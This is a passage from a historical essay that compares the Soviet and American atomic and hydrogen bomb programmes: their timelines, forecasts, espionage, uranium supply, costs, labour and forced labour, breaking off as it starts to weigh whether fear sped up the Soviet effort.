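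Truman announced his decision to develop the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, and Stalin committed the Soviet Union to it in two decrees about four weeks later. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) dates the high-priority Soviet programme to the success of RDS-1 in August 1949. Holloway, however, says that Soviet physicists recommended going ahead that summer but Beria did nothing until he heard of Truman's announcement. Counting from the 1950 decisions, the Americans took 33 months to reach a two-stage test and the Soviets took 69.

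Nearly all of this difference comes from the time each side took to find the two-stage idea. Both started with the "classical Super", a design in which an atomic bomb was supposed to set off a long cylinder of liquid deuterium. By the end of 1950, calculations on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had confirmed the Americans' suspicion that it would fail. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam set out the two-stage design in a report of 9 March 1951, and the Mike test followed 20 months later. Los Alamos had chosen the test date in September 1951 and met it exactly.

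The Soviets gave up the same failed design only in 1954. Holloway thinks the American tests that spring prompted them to find the two-stage idea, which the Soviets tested about 20 months later. So both countries took about the same time to turn the idea into a bomb once they had it. We can't conclude that coercion delayed the idea itself, because American physicists began thinking about a hydrogen bomb in 1941 and 1942, about four years before Soviet ones, and had better computers.

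### From the atomic bomb to the two-stage bomb in five countries

Britain, France and China also developed two-stage bombs after atomic ones, which gives three more intervals to compare. Each interval in the table ends with the country's first two-stage test above one megaton.

| Country | First atomic test | First two-stage test above one megaton | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 32 |
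| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 61 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 75 |
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 88 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 102 |

The type of government does not predict the order. The three democracies' intervals differ by up to 41 months, while the Soviet and American intervals differ by only 13. Later countries did not always move faster either, as France was the fourth to test an atomic bomb but then took the longest to test a hydrogen bomb. The intervals also depend heavily on when each government decided to pursue a hydrogen bomb. The American interval includes more than four years before Truman's decision, when the work had low priority, whereas China began its hydrogen bomb research well before its first atomic test.

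Britain is a useful comparison because it started late, like the Soviet Union, but was a liberal country rather than a coercive one. Its government decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947 and tested one 69 months later. This was 21 months slower than the Soviet crash programme, even though several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Britain was much quicker with the hydrogen bomb. The cabinet approved the project in July 1954, and the first test above one megaton came 39 months later, compared with 69 months for the Soviet Union. A weaker two-stage device had already worked in May 1957.

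Some of Britain's advantage on the hydrogen bomb came from its later start. By 1954 American tests had shown that bombs of many megatons were possible, which Stalin's scientists did not know when they began in 1950. On the atomic bomb, Britain had a smaller economy than the Soviet Union and gave the project lower priority. Britain's record therefore does not support a general rule that free countries catch up faster, or more slowly, than dictatorships.

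### What Americans expected

American forecasts made the Soviet bomb seem early. In September 1945 Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on its effort. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter". A 20-year wait would have put the first Soviet test in 1965, 16 years after it took place in 1949.

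In 1946, Bethe and another physicist, Frederick Seitz, published an estimate of five years, or about 1951, based on a country's incentives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium. Szilard had told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years, also about 1951. In September 1948, less than a year before the first Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a test and mid-1953 as the probable one, which was almost four years too late.

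Senator Arthur Vandenberg's guess in December 1945, by contrast, was too short. He thought the Soviets might need only two years to build a bomb, which would have been within weeks of the deadline the Soviet government set six months later. By April 1946 he had raised his estimate to five years.

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally predicted later dates for the first Soviet bomb and were more wrong. Groves had two reasons to expect a late date. He had built the American factories and knew that industry was the hard part, and he thought a ruined Soviet economy could not repeat that work. He also knew, as few others did, that an organization he controlled had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But geologists had hardly looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the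 war thought mainly about the physics, which they knew those colleagues could master.

According to Gordin, the physicists' forecasts were closer than Groves's partly by luck. The shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry slowed the Soviets most, as Groves had expected. Gordin thinks Groves erred in assuming normal circumstances, when Stalin could force the economy to serve the bomb however much the population suffered. Groves also seems to have left Soviet espionage out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than any other forecaster.

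American intelligence could do little to correct these mistakes because it had no agents in the Soviet Union. The agencies also did not share what they knew, and the armed services had their own interests. The air force, which would carry American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the navy preferred a later date. The CIA tracked Soviet production of heavy water, which can be used in a reactor that makes plutonium. According to the Wilson Center, it did not know that the Soviets had chosen graphite instead.

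Gordin's pattern fits only some of the forecasts. Bethe was an insider who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, yet his forecast was among the best. The CIA knew less about the bomb than he did, and the date it considered probable was less accurate. The pattern fits Groves well, and also Oppenheimer, who wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come" and later called this a bad guess. A handful of statements, some of them made to persuade Congress, is not enough to establish a rule about secrecy and error.

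The forecasts are also hard to score because few forecasters explained what they meant by having the bomb, which could mean a working reactor, a first test or a stock of usable weapons. The difference mattered in the Soviet case. The United States used its bomb in war three weeks after its first test, but Shamberg says that the Soviets made the first production copies of RDS-1 only in 1950, then took them apart and stored them at Arzamas-16 instead of giving them to the armed forces. People also said "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the date of the forecast.

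## Allowing for espionage, uranium supply and war damage

The Soviet crash programme took 48 months to reach a first test, and the American one took 34. To judge from these times how well each country organized its project, we have to estimate how many months espionage saved the Soviets and how many they lost to the uranium shortage and war damage.

### What the stolen material saved

Kurchatov noted in 1944 that his latest batch of material from Soviet agents ran to about 3,000 pages, and Ord cites a later Soviet estimate of 10,000 pages in total. By early 1942 the Soviets knew that Britain, America and Germany were all working on a bomb. In March 1943 they learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. Descriptions of the implosion bomb followed in 1945. Ord dates Fuchs's detailed description to October, while a 1995 review of Holloway's book in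 The New York Review of Books dates it to June. On either date, it arrived within a few months of the start of the crash programme.

Writers often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, though Ord warns that nobody can know for sure. He cites the nuclear weapons historian Richard Rhodes, who puts it at two years. Rhodes reasons mainly that without spies the Soviets would have learned of the plutonium route only in August 1945, when the Smyth Report came out, instead of March 1943. This assumes that they would not have found it themselves, which is plausible because they overlooked for three years an openly published article in which American physicists reported discovering neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium.

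But the interval Rhodes counts falls before the crash programme began. Kurchatov's laboratory then had fewer than 100 staff and very little uranium, so it could not do much with what it learned. A crash programme could probably have repeated that work in well under two years, so his figure is probably too large a correction to the 48 months.

Khariton told Higgins that espionage had brought the first test forward by "two or three years". He seems to assume that, without the American plans, he and his colleagues would have continued with the bomb they were already designing in 1945. They tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951, 25 months after RDS-1, which roughly fits his estimate. The comparison is loose because work on RDS-1 took up the designers' time but also gave them experience and working factories. Khariton was defending the physicists in the dispute over credit, so he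 had little reason to exaggerate what the spies contributed.

Espionage would have helped the Soviets more if they had not had to recheck the material in case it was false. They could not check some of it until they had plutonium. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Fuchs's warning that plutonium tends to split spontaneously was completely new to them, because they had no samples to measure. So the spies mainly helped the Soviets avoid choosing wrong routes, but the Soviets still had to do the calculations and build the factories.

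The Smyth Report helped Soviet scientists check the stolen material, and in one case it gave them new information. Its first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can slow or stop the reaction. American officials cut the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

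Espionage may not have saved any time in enriching uranium. Before the war, Soviet scientists favoured centrifuges, which separate the two forms of uranium by spinning them as a gas. According to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), they switched to the American method of forcing the gas through porous barriers because they knew it worked and had blueprints of the Oak Ridge plant. Ord says centrifuges later proved about 50 times more efficient. But nobody had a practical one in the 1940s, so the switch may have been right at the time.

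All these estimates also depend on how good Soviet physicists were without help, and the evidence on that is mixed. RAND, an American research organization, studied Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and judged Soviet nuclear physics to be as advanced as any country's, according to *Time* magazine. Two Soviet physicists, for instance, were the first to prove that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. *The New York Review of Books*, however, calls the field "not very strong" and points out that the main Soviet cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, began normal operation only at the end of 1940. RAND's judgment was based on published papers, which would show the quality of the ideas better than the number of people and machines available to carry them out.

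### What Hiroshima proved

Ord compares an early bomb project to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government could spend a fortune and get nothing, so most governments held back. Hiroshima removed that risk by showing that a bomb could be built. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov had asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, but three months later Stalin ordered the crash programme.

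Hiroshima's proof that an atomic bomb would work helped the Soviet programme a great deal, but most of that benefit falls outside the 48 months the crash programme took, because the programme began two weeks after the bombing. Without the bombing, Stalin would have started later, and nobody can say how much later. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), a study of the agency's forecasts, Steury calls the advantage of certainty "incalculable".

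The proof probably saved less time within the 48 months. It settled an argument among the physicists, who had been reluctant to drop their own design for an American one that might not work. It did not let them skip many steps, since Holloway says the Soviets pursued every route to bomb material, as the Americans had. Britain, which had the same proof, took 69 months.

### Uranium before and after May 1945

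The Soviet Union started with very little uranium. Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021) traces the shortage to the 1920s and 1930s, when the state had banned private prospectors and saw no practical use for uranium that would justify the cost of mining it. Scientists had to look for ore themselves, mostly in one part of Central Asia where the deposits were poor and scattered. They had 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits.

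In spring 1945 the political police, who had taken over the mines, counted 430 tons of available ore. Steury says that Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium. At those grades, the ore would have yielded between four and nine tons of uranium, but the first experimental reactor needed 46.

The Americans and British controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore through the Combined Development Trust, their joint purchasing body. To keep German stocks out of Soviet hands, American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was about to pass to the Soviets, and American aircraft bombed a uranium plant north of Berlin on Groves's orders. From April 1946, Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium.

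The Soviets still found a good deal of uranium in Germany. A search team reached the bombed plant at Oranienburg and recovered nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, followed company records to a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had about ten Neustadts, and they visited nine before finding more than 100 tons in barrels at a leather tannery in the last one. In 1946 Kurchatov put the total brought from Germany at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds.

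Kurchatov thought this uranium had saved a year, but writers disagree about what he meant. Holloway applies the year to the experimental reactor, Ord to the first plutonium reactor and Oleynikov to the whole project. Holloway's reading is the easiest to check. The experimental reactor started in December 1946 on German uranium. The plant that made its fuel opened a workshop for rich imported ore in the first half of 1947, so without the German stock the plant could plausibly have fuelled the reactor around the end of that year. Whether the bomb would also have been a year late depends on what else was delaying it.

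After that, the project relied mainly on mines in Eastern Europe. In 1946 Soviet geologists found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia. These deposits and older Czech mines nearby supplied most of the uranium for the early programme.

### Whether faster design work could have helped

If uranium was the bottleneck, faster work by the bomb's designers could not have brought the test forward. This is true of the final months, because by Shamberg's account the design was ready seven months before the test, and a quicker team would have waited longer for plutonium. Plutonium remained scarce after the test. Khariton suggested to Higgins that the Soviet Union had no bombs between its first two tests, although Shamberg says it made a few in 1950.

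Organization also made a difference. By the summer of 1945 the Soviets had enough uranium for the experimental reactor, but they needed about 18 more months to start it because they had to turn dirty oxide into very pure metal, which they had first made by the kilogram only in autumn 1944. In November 1946 the fuel plant found nearly 100 times the permitted amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons, in its uranium. Investigators blamed a batch of graphite used in the casting moulds. Nikolaus Riehl, the German chemist who advised the plant, blamed the police officers who had swept up the oxide at Oranienburg along with dirt from a shed that had once held boric acid. On either account, careless handling caused the contamination, and better management could have prevented it.

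The German stock may also have been enough for the production reactor. The two reactors together needed 196 tons of uranium. Since uranium oxide is about 85 per cent uranium, Kurchatov's 300 tons would have yielded up to 255 tons. But the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt come to only a little over 200 tons, which would have yielded about 170. The rest would then have had to come from the new mines. In either case, by 1947 refining the ore and building the reactor were probably delaying the Soviets more than the shortage of ore was.

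American intelligence analysts put too much trust in the uranium argument. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium is used to make uranium metal, and the CIA calculated that this much could produce up to 60 tons of the metal a month. Its analysts dismissed the result because it did not fit their estimate of Soviet ore, which they had based on pre-war geology. In June 1947 they concluded that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was January 1950, which turned out to be four months too late.

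### War damage and German equipment

The effects of war damage and weak industry are hard to put into months, but Groves made one attempt in September 1945. Gordin quotes him as allowing the Soviets three years for the science and five years, "by major effort", for the industrial problems. He apparently counted both from the same start, because he gave seven to ten years for the whole job at a peacetime pace. His five-year estimate is 26 months longer than the Americans took. It covers the uranium shortage as well as damaged industry, but leaves out espionage.

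The Soviets went from their first reactor to a production reactor four months faster than the Americans, which suggests a smaller handicap. A severely damaged industry could hardly have done that without help.

Much of that help came from Germany. In 1945 Soviet physicists were sitting on packing cases and sharing a single electrical meter between laboratories. Soldiers then filled about 750 boxes with equipment from the Berlin laboratory of the physicist Manfred von Ardenne. According to Oleynikov, nearly all the electronic components the Soviet Union used over the next five years were German. The control board at the test site contained 200 relays from a factory that had made V-2 rockets. Soviet laboratories could also still buy equipment abroad, and Kurchatov's spent $250,000 on American instruments after May 1945.

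The German specialists had less effect on the date of the first test. Holloway puts the number taken to the Soviet Union at about 200, while Oleynikov counts almost 300 Germans, including prisoners of war, at von Ardenne's institute alone by the late 1940s. Most of the leading specialists worked on enriching uranium, but RDS-1 used plutonium. Riehl was the main exception, and after the test he received the title Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

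Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian weapons laboratory, concludes that German resources saved the Soviet programme up to five years. This looks too high. He accepts Kurchatov's estimate that the uranium saved one year, so equipment and specialists would have to account for the other four.

### From 48 months to a range

The table below estimates how long the Soviet crash programme would have taken without espionage, but with American supplies of ore and an undamaged, American-sized industry. The estimate adds one to three years for espionage. It subtracts no more than a year for uranium, because the German finds had already relieved the worst of the shortage. It also subtracts 6 to 24 months for war damage and weak industry, but this figure is a guess. The last two allowances total 6 to 36 months, a range that includes the 26 months implied by Groves.

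| Step | Fastest case (months) | Slowest case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme as it happened | 48 | 48 |
| Remove espionage | +12 | +36 |
| Supply enough ore from the start | −12 | 0 |
| Remove war damage and industrial weakness | −24 | −6 |
| Adjusted time | 24 | 78 |

The Americans took 34 months. After these adjustments, the Soviet organization could have been 10 months faster than the American one or 44 months slower, so the dates alone cannot show which country organized the work better. The table also leaves out any time the Soviets saved after August 1945 because Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work. Including it would raise both Soviet totals.

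### Why the savings do not add up

The table is also crude because it assumes that every month gained or lost on one task moved the test by a month. But the designers and the plutonium plants worked at the same time, and the test had to wait for whichever finished last. Suppose the German uranium brought the plutonium forward by a year and the stolen plans saved the designers two years.

| Case | Design ready | Plutonium ready | Delay to the test |
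|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | January 1949 | August 1949 | None |
| No German uranium | January 1949 | August 1950 | 12 months |
| No stolen plans | January 1951 | August 1949 | 17 months |
| Neither | January 1951 | August 1950 | 17 months |

In this example, the Soviets would have tested in January 1951 without espionage or German uranium, because the lack of that uranium would have added no delay while the designers were still at work. Adding the two savings together would instead put the test in August 1952, three years later than the actual one. Delays add up only when one task has to wait for another, as when late uranium metal holds up a reactor and the reactor then breaks down. Espionage helped with reactors as well as bomb design, so some of the time it saved may add to the time saved by German uranium. But adding Khariton's three years to Kurchatov's one, which would date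 an unaided Soviet bomb to 1953, would almost certainly count some months twice.

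## Pricing the two programmes

The dates don't show which country organized its project better, partly because a government can finish sooner by using more money and labour. A programme that needed several times its rival's resources to keep pace would look less impressive. But the costs are harder to compare than the dates, because the Americans bought nearly everything for dollars from private firms and workers, while the Soviet state set its own prices and wages and could order factories to deliver.

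### The American bill

Ord counts $1.83 billion of American spending up to the end of August 1945, close to the often-quoted $2 billion and equal to about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of that year's gross domestic product (GDP). The whole project cost about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP, which equals nine days of American war spending or a third of what the government spent on tanks.

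Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the bomb material, took 80 per cent of the American programme's money. Los Alamos and all other research took 8 per cent, or about $150 million. About two-thirds of the total went on building plants and one-third on running them, so a fair comparison of the two programmes' costs has to look mostly at construction.

Scientists cost little, but Ord points out that they were very scarce, and no government could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war. Construction materials were scarce too. In September 1942 the project received AA-1 priority, which put its orders ahead of most others. So even the American cost figures, which are much better than the Soviet ones, only partly reflect the resources the project took from other users.

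### What the Soviet documents record

The Soviet government never drew up a full budget for its project. The Russian historian Evgenii Artemov reports in *Mobilization and Competition in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2019) that builders could start on a plant before anyone had approved its design or estimated its cost. The state paid "according to actual need" and told the finance ministry how much to set aside. Firms working for the project could also borrow freely from the State Bank, and the government later repaid the loans.

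The best rouble figures come from the plan for the atomic industry that Stalin approved in October 1949. It allowed 20 billion roubles for construction and equipment from 1950 to 1954. A year later the government raised this to 27 billion, and actual spending was higher still (Artemov, *The Components of the Soviet Atomic Project's Success*, 2020). The planners did not calculate running costs (Artemov, *The Atomic Project in the National Economic Planning System*, 2020).

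Artemov also puts the project's share of all Soviet capital investment (spending on buildings and equipment) at 3 per cent from 1946 to 1950 and 4 per cent in the next five-year plan. Both figures are too low because they exclude what other ministries invested to supply the project. According to Shamberg, hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories took part.

Some of the Soviet programme's costs ended up in other ministries' accounts. In September 1948 the Special Committee chose a car factory under construction in Novosibirsk, in Siberia, as the site for another uranium metal plant. The car ministry had already spent 60 million roubles on the factory, twice the 30 million that the government had approved in 1946 for the first buildings at Khariton's weapons laboratory. Nobody told the ministry about the plan until the government ordered it to hand over the site, with all its buildings,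 within a month.

### Why converting roubles into dollars fails

Moscow set the official exchange rate by decree, so it can't be used to compare the costs of the two programmes. Until March 1950 a dollar was worth 5.30 roubles, and after that 4. The 20 billion roubles in the October 1949 plan came to $3.8 billion at the old rate and $5 billion at the new one, although they paid for the same plants either way.

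A better method is to list the labour and machinery that each project used and price both lists in one currency. But the answer depends on which country's prices we choose. In the invented example below, a worker costs 3 units a month in America and an excavator 5. In the Soviet Union, where labour is cheap and machines are scarce, a worker costs 1 and an excavator 6.

| Building site | Workers | Excavators | Cost at American prices | Cost at Soviet prices |
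|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 10 | 1 | 35 | 16 |
| American | 4 | 3 | 27 | 22 |

The Soviet site is 30 per cent more expensive than the American one at American prices, but the American site is almost 40 per cent more expensive at Soviet prices. Both comparisons are valid. They differ because each country uses more of whatever is cheap at home, so its project tends to look wasteful at the other country's prices.

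A further problem with Soviet prices is that a rouble bought more for the atomic project than for other customers, who could have the money and still receive nothing. The project's orders went out on forms with a red stripe across the page, and suppliers knew they could be prosecuted for failing to deliver.

*Bonuses for Scientific Work on Special Government Assignments* (2024), by the Belarusian economist Aleksandr Kozlov, describes the rewards that followed the first Soviet test. The government set aside 16.5 million roubles for prizes. Kurchatov and Khariton received a million each, roughly 140 years' pay for an average worker, along with furnished houses, country houses and free travel within the Soviet Union for life. These benefits are hard to price in roubles because few Soviet citizens could have bought them.

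Artemov nevertheless reports that the first bombs cost about the same in both countries, and that American spending from 1941 to 1950 roughly equalled Soviet spending from 1945 to 1953. He calls these estimates very approximate and does not explain the currency conversion, so they might be right but are weak evidence. Even if spending was equal, the programmes were equally efficient only if both countries had made similar amounts of bomb material by the end of those periods.

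### Shares of investment and electricity

Comparing each project with the size of its own economy avoids the need for an exchange rate. If investment made up about a fifth of Soviet output, then 3 per cent of investment was about 0.6 per cent of output. The Soviets spent that share on average for five years, or about 3 per cent of one year's output in total. The Americans spent about 0.5 per cent of one year's GDP on building their plants. By this measure, the Soviet Union spent about six times as large a share of its economy on construction. The multiple is between four and eight if investment was anywhere from 15 to 25 per cent of output.

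This ratio overstates the cost of the first Soviet bomb, because the five years run to the end of 1950 and include plants for making many more. The Soviet Union was also poorer than the United States and had a much smaller economy, so similar plants would have taken a larger share of that economy however well they were managed. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of efficiency, though it is a fair measure of how much the Soviet government was willing to give up.

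Electricity use is another possible yardstick, since a kilowatt-hour is the same in both countries. It works best for enrichment plants, which use enormous amounts of power. But RDS-1, the first Soviet bomb, used plutonium, while the Americans spent most of their money on enriched uranium, so comparing the electricity used before each first test would make the American effort look too large.

### Counting people

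Labour is the most useful common measure if both counts cover the same kinds of work. The American programme's workforce reached about 125,000 in June 1944, or 0.9 workers for every 1,000 of the country's 138 million people. This count includes contractors' employees but leaves out several thousand soldiers and, presumably, the miners in the Belgian Congo who dug much of the ore.

Holloway divided the official Soviet figure for 1951, over 600,000 people, into four groups in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were mining or prospecting for it in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and production plants.

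The table below uses these rounded figures and a Soviet population of about 180 million. The last column compares each result with the American peak of 1944.

| Who counts | Soviet workers in 1951 | Per 1,000 inhabitants | Multiple of the American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600,000 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Leaving out miners in Eastern Europe | 400,000 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Leaving out all miners and prospectors | 300,000 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

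The last row is closest to the American count. Removing the miners cuts the Soviet multiple in half, so much of the apparent difference comes from the uranium shortage. The remaining Soviet workforce looks quite like the American one. About two-thirds of it was in construction, the same proportion that Ord finds in the 220,000 person-years of labour the Americans used.

Artemov reaches almost the same total for the early 1950s but divides it differently. He counts 190,000 people in Eastern European mines and ore plants, 145,000 in organizations that the atomic directorates ran directly, and 260,000 in the Interior Ministry's construction branch, for a total of 595,000. This total is incomplete, because he treats the construction branch as only one of the project's outside contractors and suppliers. Together they employed hundreds of thousands of people, he says, but the available data do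 not allow a closer count. The American count has a similar gap, since it leaves out people at firms that only sold the project steel or pumps.

The CIA's estimate of up to 460,000 people for 1950 would be 2.6 per 1,000 inhabitants, between the figures in the first two rows of the table.

The two workforces are still from different stages of the programmes. In 1944 the Americans were racing to make their first bombs, while by 1951 the Soviets had tested one and were building a stockpile. The Atomic Energy Commission's workforce in 1951 would be a better comparison, because the Americans were by then building new plants and working on the hydrogen bomb. If the commission and its contractors employed 100,000 to 150,000 people, in a population of about 155 million, then the Soviet programme, excluding miners, employed a share of its population 1.7 to 2.6 times as large. The choice of year therefore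 matters less than whether miners are counted. Figures from before the first Soviet test are vaguer, and Holloway says only that the sites employed hundreds of thousands of people in the late 1940s, including builders.

### Putting a price on forced labour

According to Artemov, more than half of the builders on Soviet atomic sites were at first prisoners and other forced labourers, including prisoners of war and people the state had deported or brought back from abroad. Prisoners of war, deportees and political convicts also made up a considerable part of the workforce in the Eastern European uranium mines, which supplied 80 per cent of the project's ore. In research, they made up no more than 5 per cent of the scientific and technical staff.

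We can price the prisoners' labour in three ways. The first is by what the project paid for it, which might cover food, guards and barracks but little in wages. This is the cost a Soviet manager saw. The second is by the wage of a free worker doing the same job, which is closer to the value of the work. The third is by what the prisoners would have demanded to do the work voluntarily. That would include compensation for hunger, danger and lost liberty, which no Soviet account includes.

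The second method could add roughly a sixth to the planned cost of construction and equipment. If half of the Interior Ministry's 260,000 builders were prisoners who received nothing, paying those 130,000 people the average Soviet wage of about 600 roubles a month would have cost about 940 million roubles a year. The revised plan for 1950 to 1954 allowed an average of 5.4 billion roubles a year for construction and equipment.

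This figure is probably too high for the early 1950s, when soldiers were replacing the prisoners, and the camps cost money to run. The correction could be larger for the late 1940s, when construction budgets were smaller and there were more prisoners. Either way, the missing wages alone probably do not make up most of the project's cost.

Free workers' wages are not a reliable guide either, because they were not entirely free. The state assigned graduates to the project without asking them. Conscripts who had built a plant usually had to stay and work there after their military service. Anyone who left without permission could be sentenced to corrective labour or prison. American employers who paid too little lost workers, as the high turnover on the Manhattan Project shows, and had to spend more on wages or on recruiting replacements. Soviet managers could keep people without paying what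 it would have taken to persuade them to stay.

The Soviet programme still paid its technical staff well. Boris Litvinov, later a leading weapons designer, received 1,750 roubles a month as a student trainee at Arzamas-16, almost three times the average Soviet wage. He remembered that the shops there stocked practically everything a person could want. The accounts may therefore understate the cost of prisoners while recording quite high wages for technical staff.

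Cheap labour can also lead to waste, because a manager who gets prisoners almost free has little reason to use them sparingly. Artemov says that prisoners did well at digging foundations, laying roads and cutting timber, but that problems began when they moved to more complex construction. The government replaced them with military builders, whom it considered more disciplined and better motivated. The Soviet workforce may therefore have been large partly because labour cost the project so little, although the people who did the work suffered greatly.

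### The burden on civilians

The same expense was a greater burden on the Soviet Union, which had less to spare. It had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and suffered a famine in 1946 and 1947. American civilians had lived with wartime rationing, but their country had not been a battlefield, and the bomb was a small part of its war spending.

Stalin's government ordered suppliers to meet the project's needs "regardless" of how well other parts of the economy were supplied, and Artemov concludes that this disrupted other industries. Housing, for example, was almost impossible to find in Moscow after the war, but the Special Committee gave three officials one day to find offices for the First Chief Directorate and homes for its staff. They did, which left those rooms unavailable to anyone else. By the early 1950s, housing in the atomic industry was well above the Soviet average.

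Better living conditions were a strong attraction for recruits. In a later survey in one closed atomic city, three-quarters of residents recruited in those years said they had hoped for better housing and 70 per cent for good pay and supplies, but only 36 per cent for interesting work. The camps also used food as an incentive, giving extra rations to prisoners who met their work targets. In a famine year an extra ration could be worth far more than its official price, so the financial accounts are least informative for the years when the burden was greatest.

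The bomb programme can hardly have caused the famine, because its share of national investment was small and most of its plants did not yet exist. But the government could have used some of the programme's steel, transport and labour to help its people recover from the war. It is impossible to say how many lives that might have saved. The figures also exclude the harm both countries' programmes did to people's health.

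### Efficiency and willingness to pay

A programme's efficiency is how much bomb material or how many weapons it gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Artemov argues that the Soviet project was efficient and that a command economy could therefore use resources well when it concentrated on one task. His strongest evidence is how closely production matched the plan. The government asked for 153 weapons by the end of 1954, and the country had about 150 that year. But a programme that can take whatever it needs from the rest of the economy ought to meet its targets, so meeting them is better evidence of its priority than of its efficiency.

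The Soviet project's funding encouraged waste. Artemov describes managers who asked for more money and materials than they needed and tried to get easier targets, because they could receive extra assignments at any moment. The Special Committee responded by giving the same job to rival factories so it could compare their results. Two large engineering works competed to build uranium enrichment machines, and by 1952 they had developed more than 40 designs between them, of which 17 went into production. Some of that duplication may have paid for itself through better machines.

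The Americans paid for duplication too. About a quarter of their money went on the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which Ord considers the most expensive method for the amount of enrichment it achieved. In 1943 nobody knew which method would work, so it was reasonable to pay for several. The Soviets completed the first part of a large electromagnetic plant at the end of 1950. They then found it far less efficient than gaseous diffusion, closed it and turned its buildings into a weapons factory. They had less reason than the Americans to build such a plant, because gaseous diffusion had already worked in America.

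Soviet managers saved money in some places. The design they chose for mass production combined plutonium with enriched uranium, which let them make one and a half times as many bombs from the same amount of material. Even Beria watched spending. After Beria's arrest, Avraamii Zaveniagin, a senior manager on the project, complained that Beria had refused requests for new construction with the words "To hell with you, you spend a lot of money".

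Espionage probably saved the Soviets more time than money. All scientific work made up only 8 per cent of American spending, so even if espionage had replaced Soviet research entirely, most of the cost would have remained. The stolen material could have saved larger sums only by keeping the Soviets from building a plant that would not work.

The Soviet Union had 660 nuclear weapons in 1957 and passed 1,000 in 1959, about six years after the United States. Its programme had used a larger share of the national workforce than the American one but had not yet produced as many weapons. The weapon totals do not show which country was more efficient, since the weapons differed in power and the Americans had started earlier.

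The evidence that the Soviet Union was more willing to devote resources to the bomb is much stronger. It appears in both the investment and the labour figures, even without the miners, and Stalin kept the project going at this scale while his country was still in ruins. The most likely difference in efficiency is that the Soviets used more labour per plant, because labour was cheap for the managers and machinery was scarce. That would be a result of Soviet poverty as well as of coercion, and the surviving accounts do not separate the two.

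## Judging whether fear sped up or slowed the Soviet bomb

The Soviet project could take so much labour and material from a ruined country partly because people were afraid to refuse it. Some writers conclude that terror sped up work on the bomb, and others that it caused delays. They often mean different things by "terror", which can refer to the purges of the 1930s, the threats to the bomb scientists, the power of the police over the economy, or forced labour.

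### Four things called terror

The purges came before the bomb project, so they could affect it only through the people, skills and foreign contacts that Soviet physics had lost by the time it began. During the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, the police arrested about 1.5 million people and executed half of them, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Enemies of the People* (2021). Some physicists had died a little earlier. Lev Strum, a Ukrainian who had written on nuclear physics in the journal *Nature*, confessed under torture to working for a Trotskyist underground and was shot by firing squad in Kyiv in October 1936. *Tachyons Before Tachyons* (2025), a study of his work, says that 36 other Ukrainian scientists and intellectuals died with him and that the authorities destroyed as many of his writings as they could. Matvei Bronstein, a young theorist, was executed in 1938.

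The threats to the bomb scientists came later and were mostly unspoken. Police power over the economy let Beria take goods and buildings from other ministries and have suppliers prosecuted if they failed him. Prisoners did forced labour, mining ore and building the plants. Cathcart (1994) contrasts these prisoners with the pampered scientists in *Fear and loathing in the Soviet nuclear cellar*, a review of Holloway's book. Those who survived the building sites went on to remote parts of Siberia, so that they could not talk about what they had seen. A physicist and a prisoner might both work for Beria on the same reactor, but we can learn little about the physicist's motives from the prisoner's.

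### The case that fear helped

The argument that fear sped up the Soviet bomb has four premises. The first is that uranium supply and industrial capacity held the project back more than physics did. The second is that Beria could get scarce goods faster than an ordinary minister could. The third is that he could do this because nobody dared to refuse him and civilians could not object. The fourth is that high priority, good pay and patriotism would not have worked as quickly.

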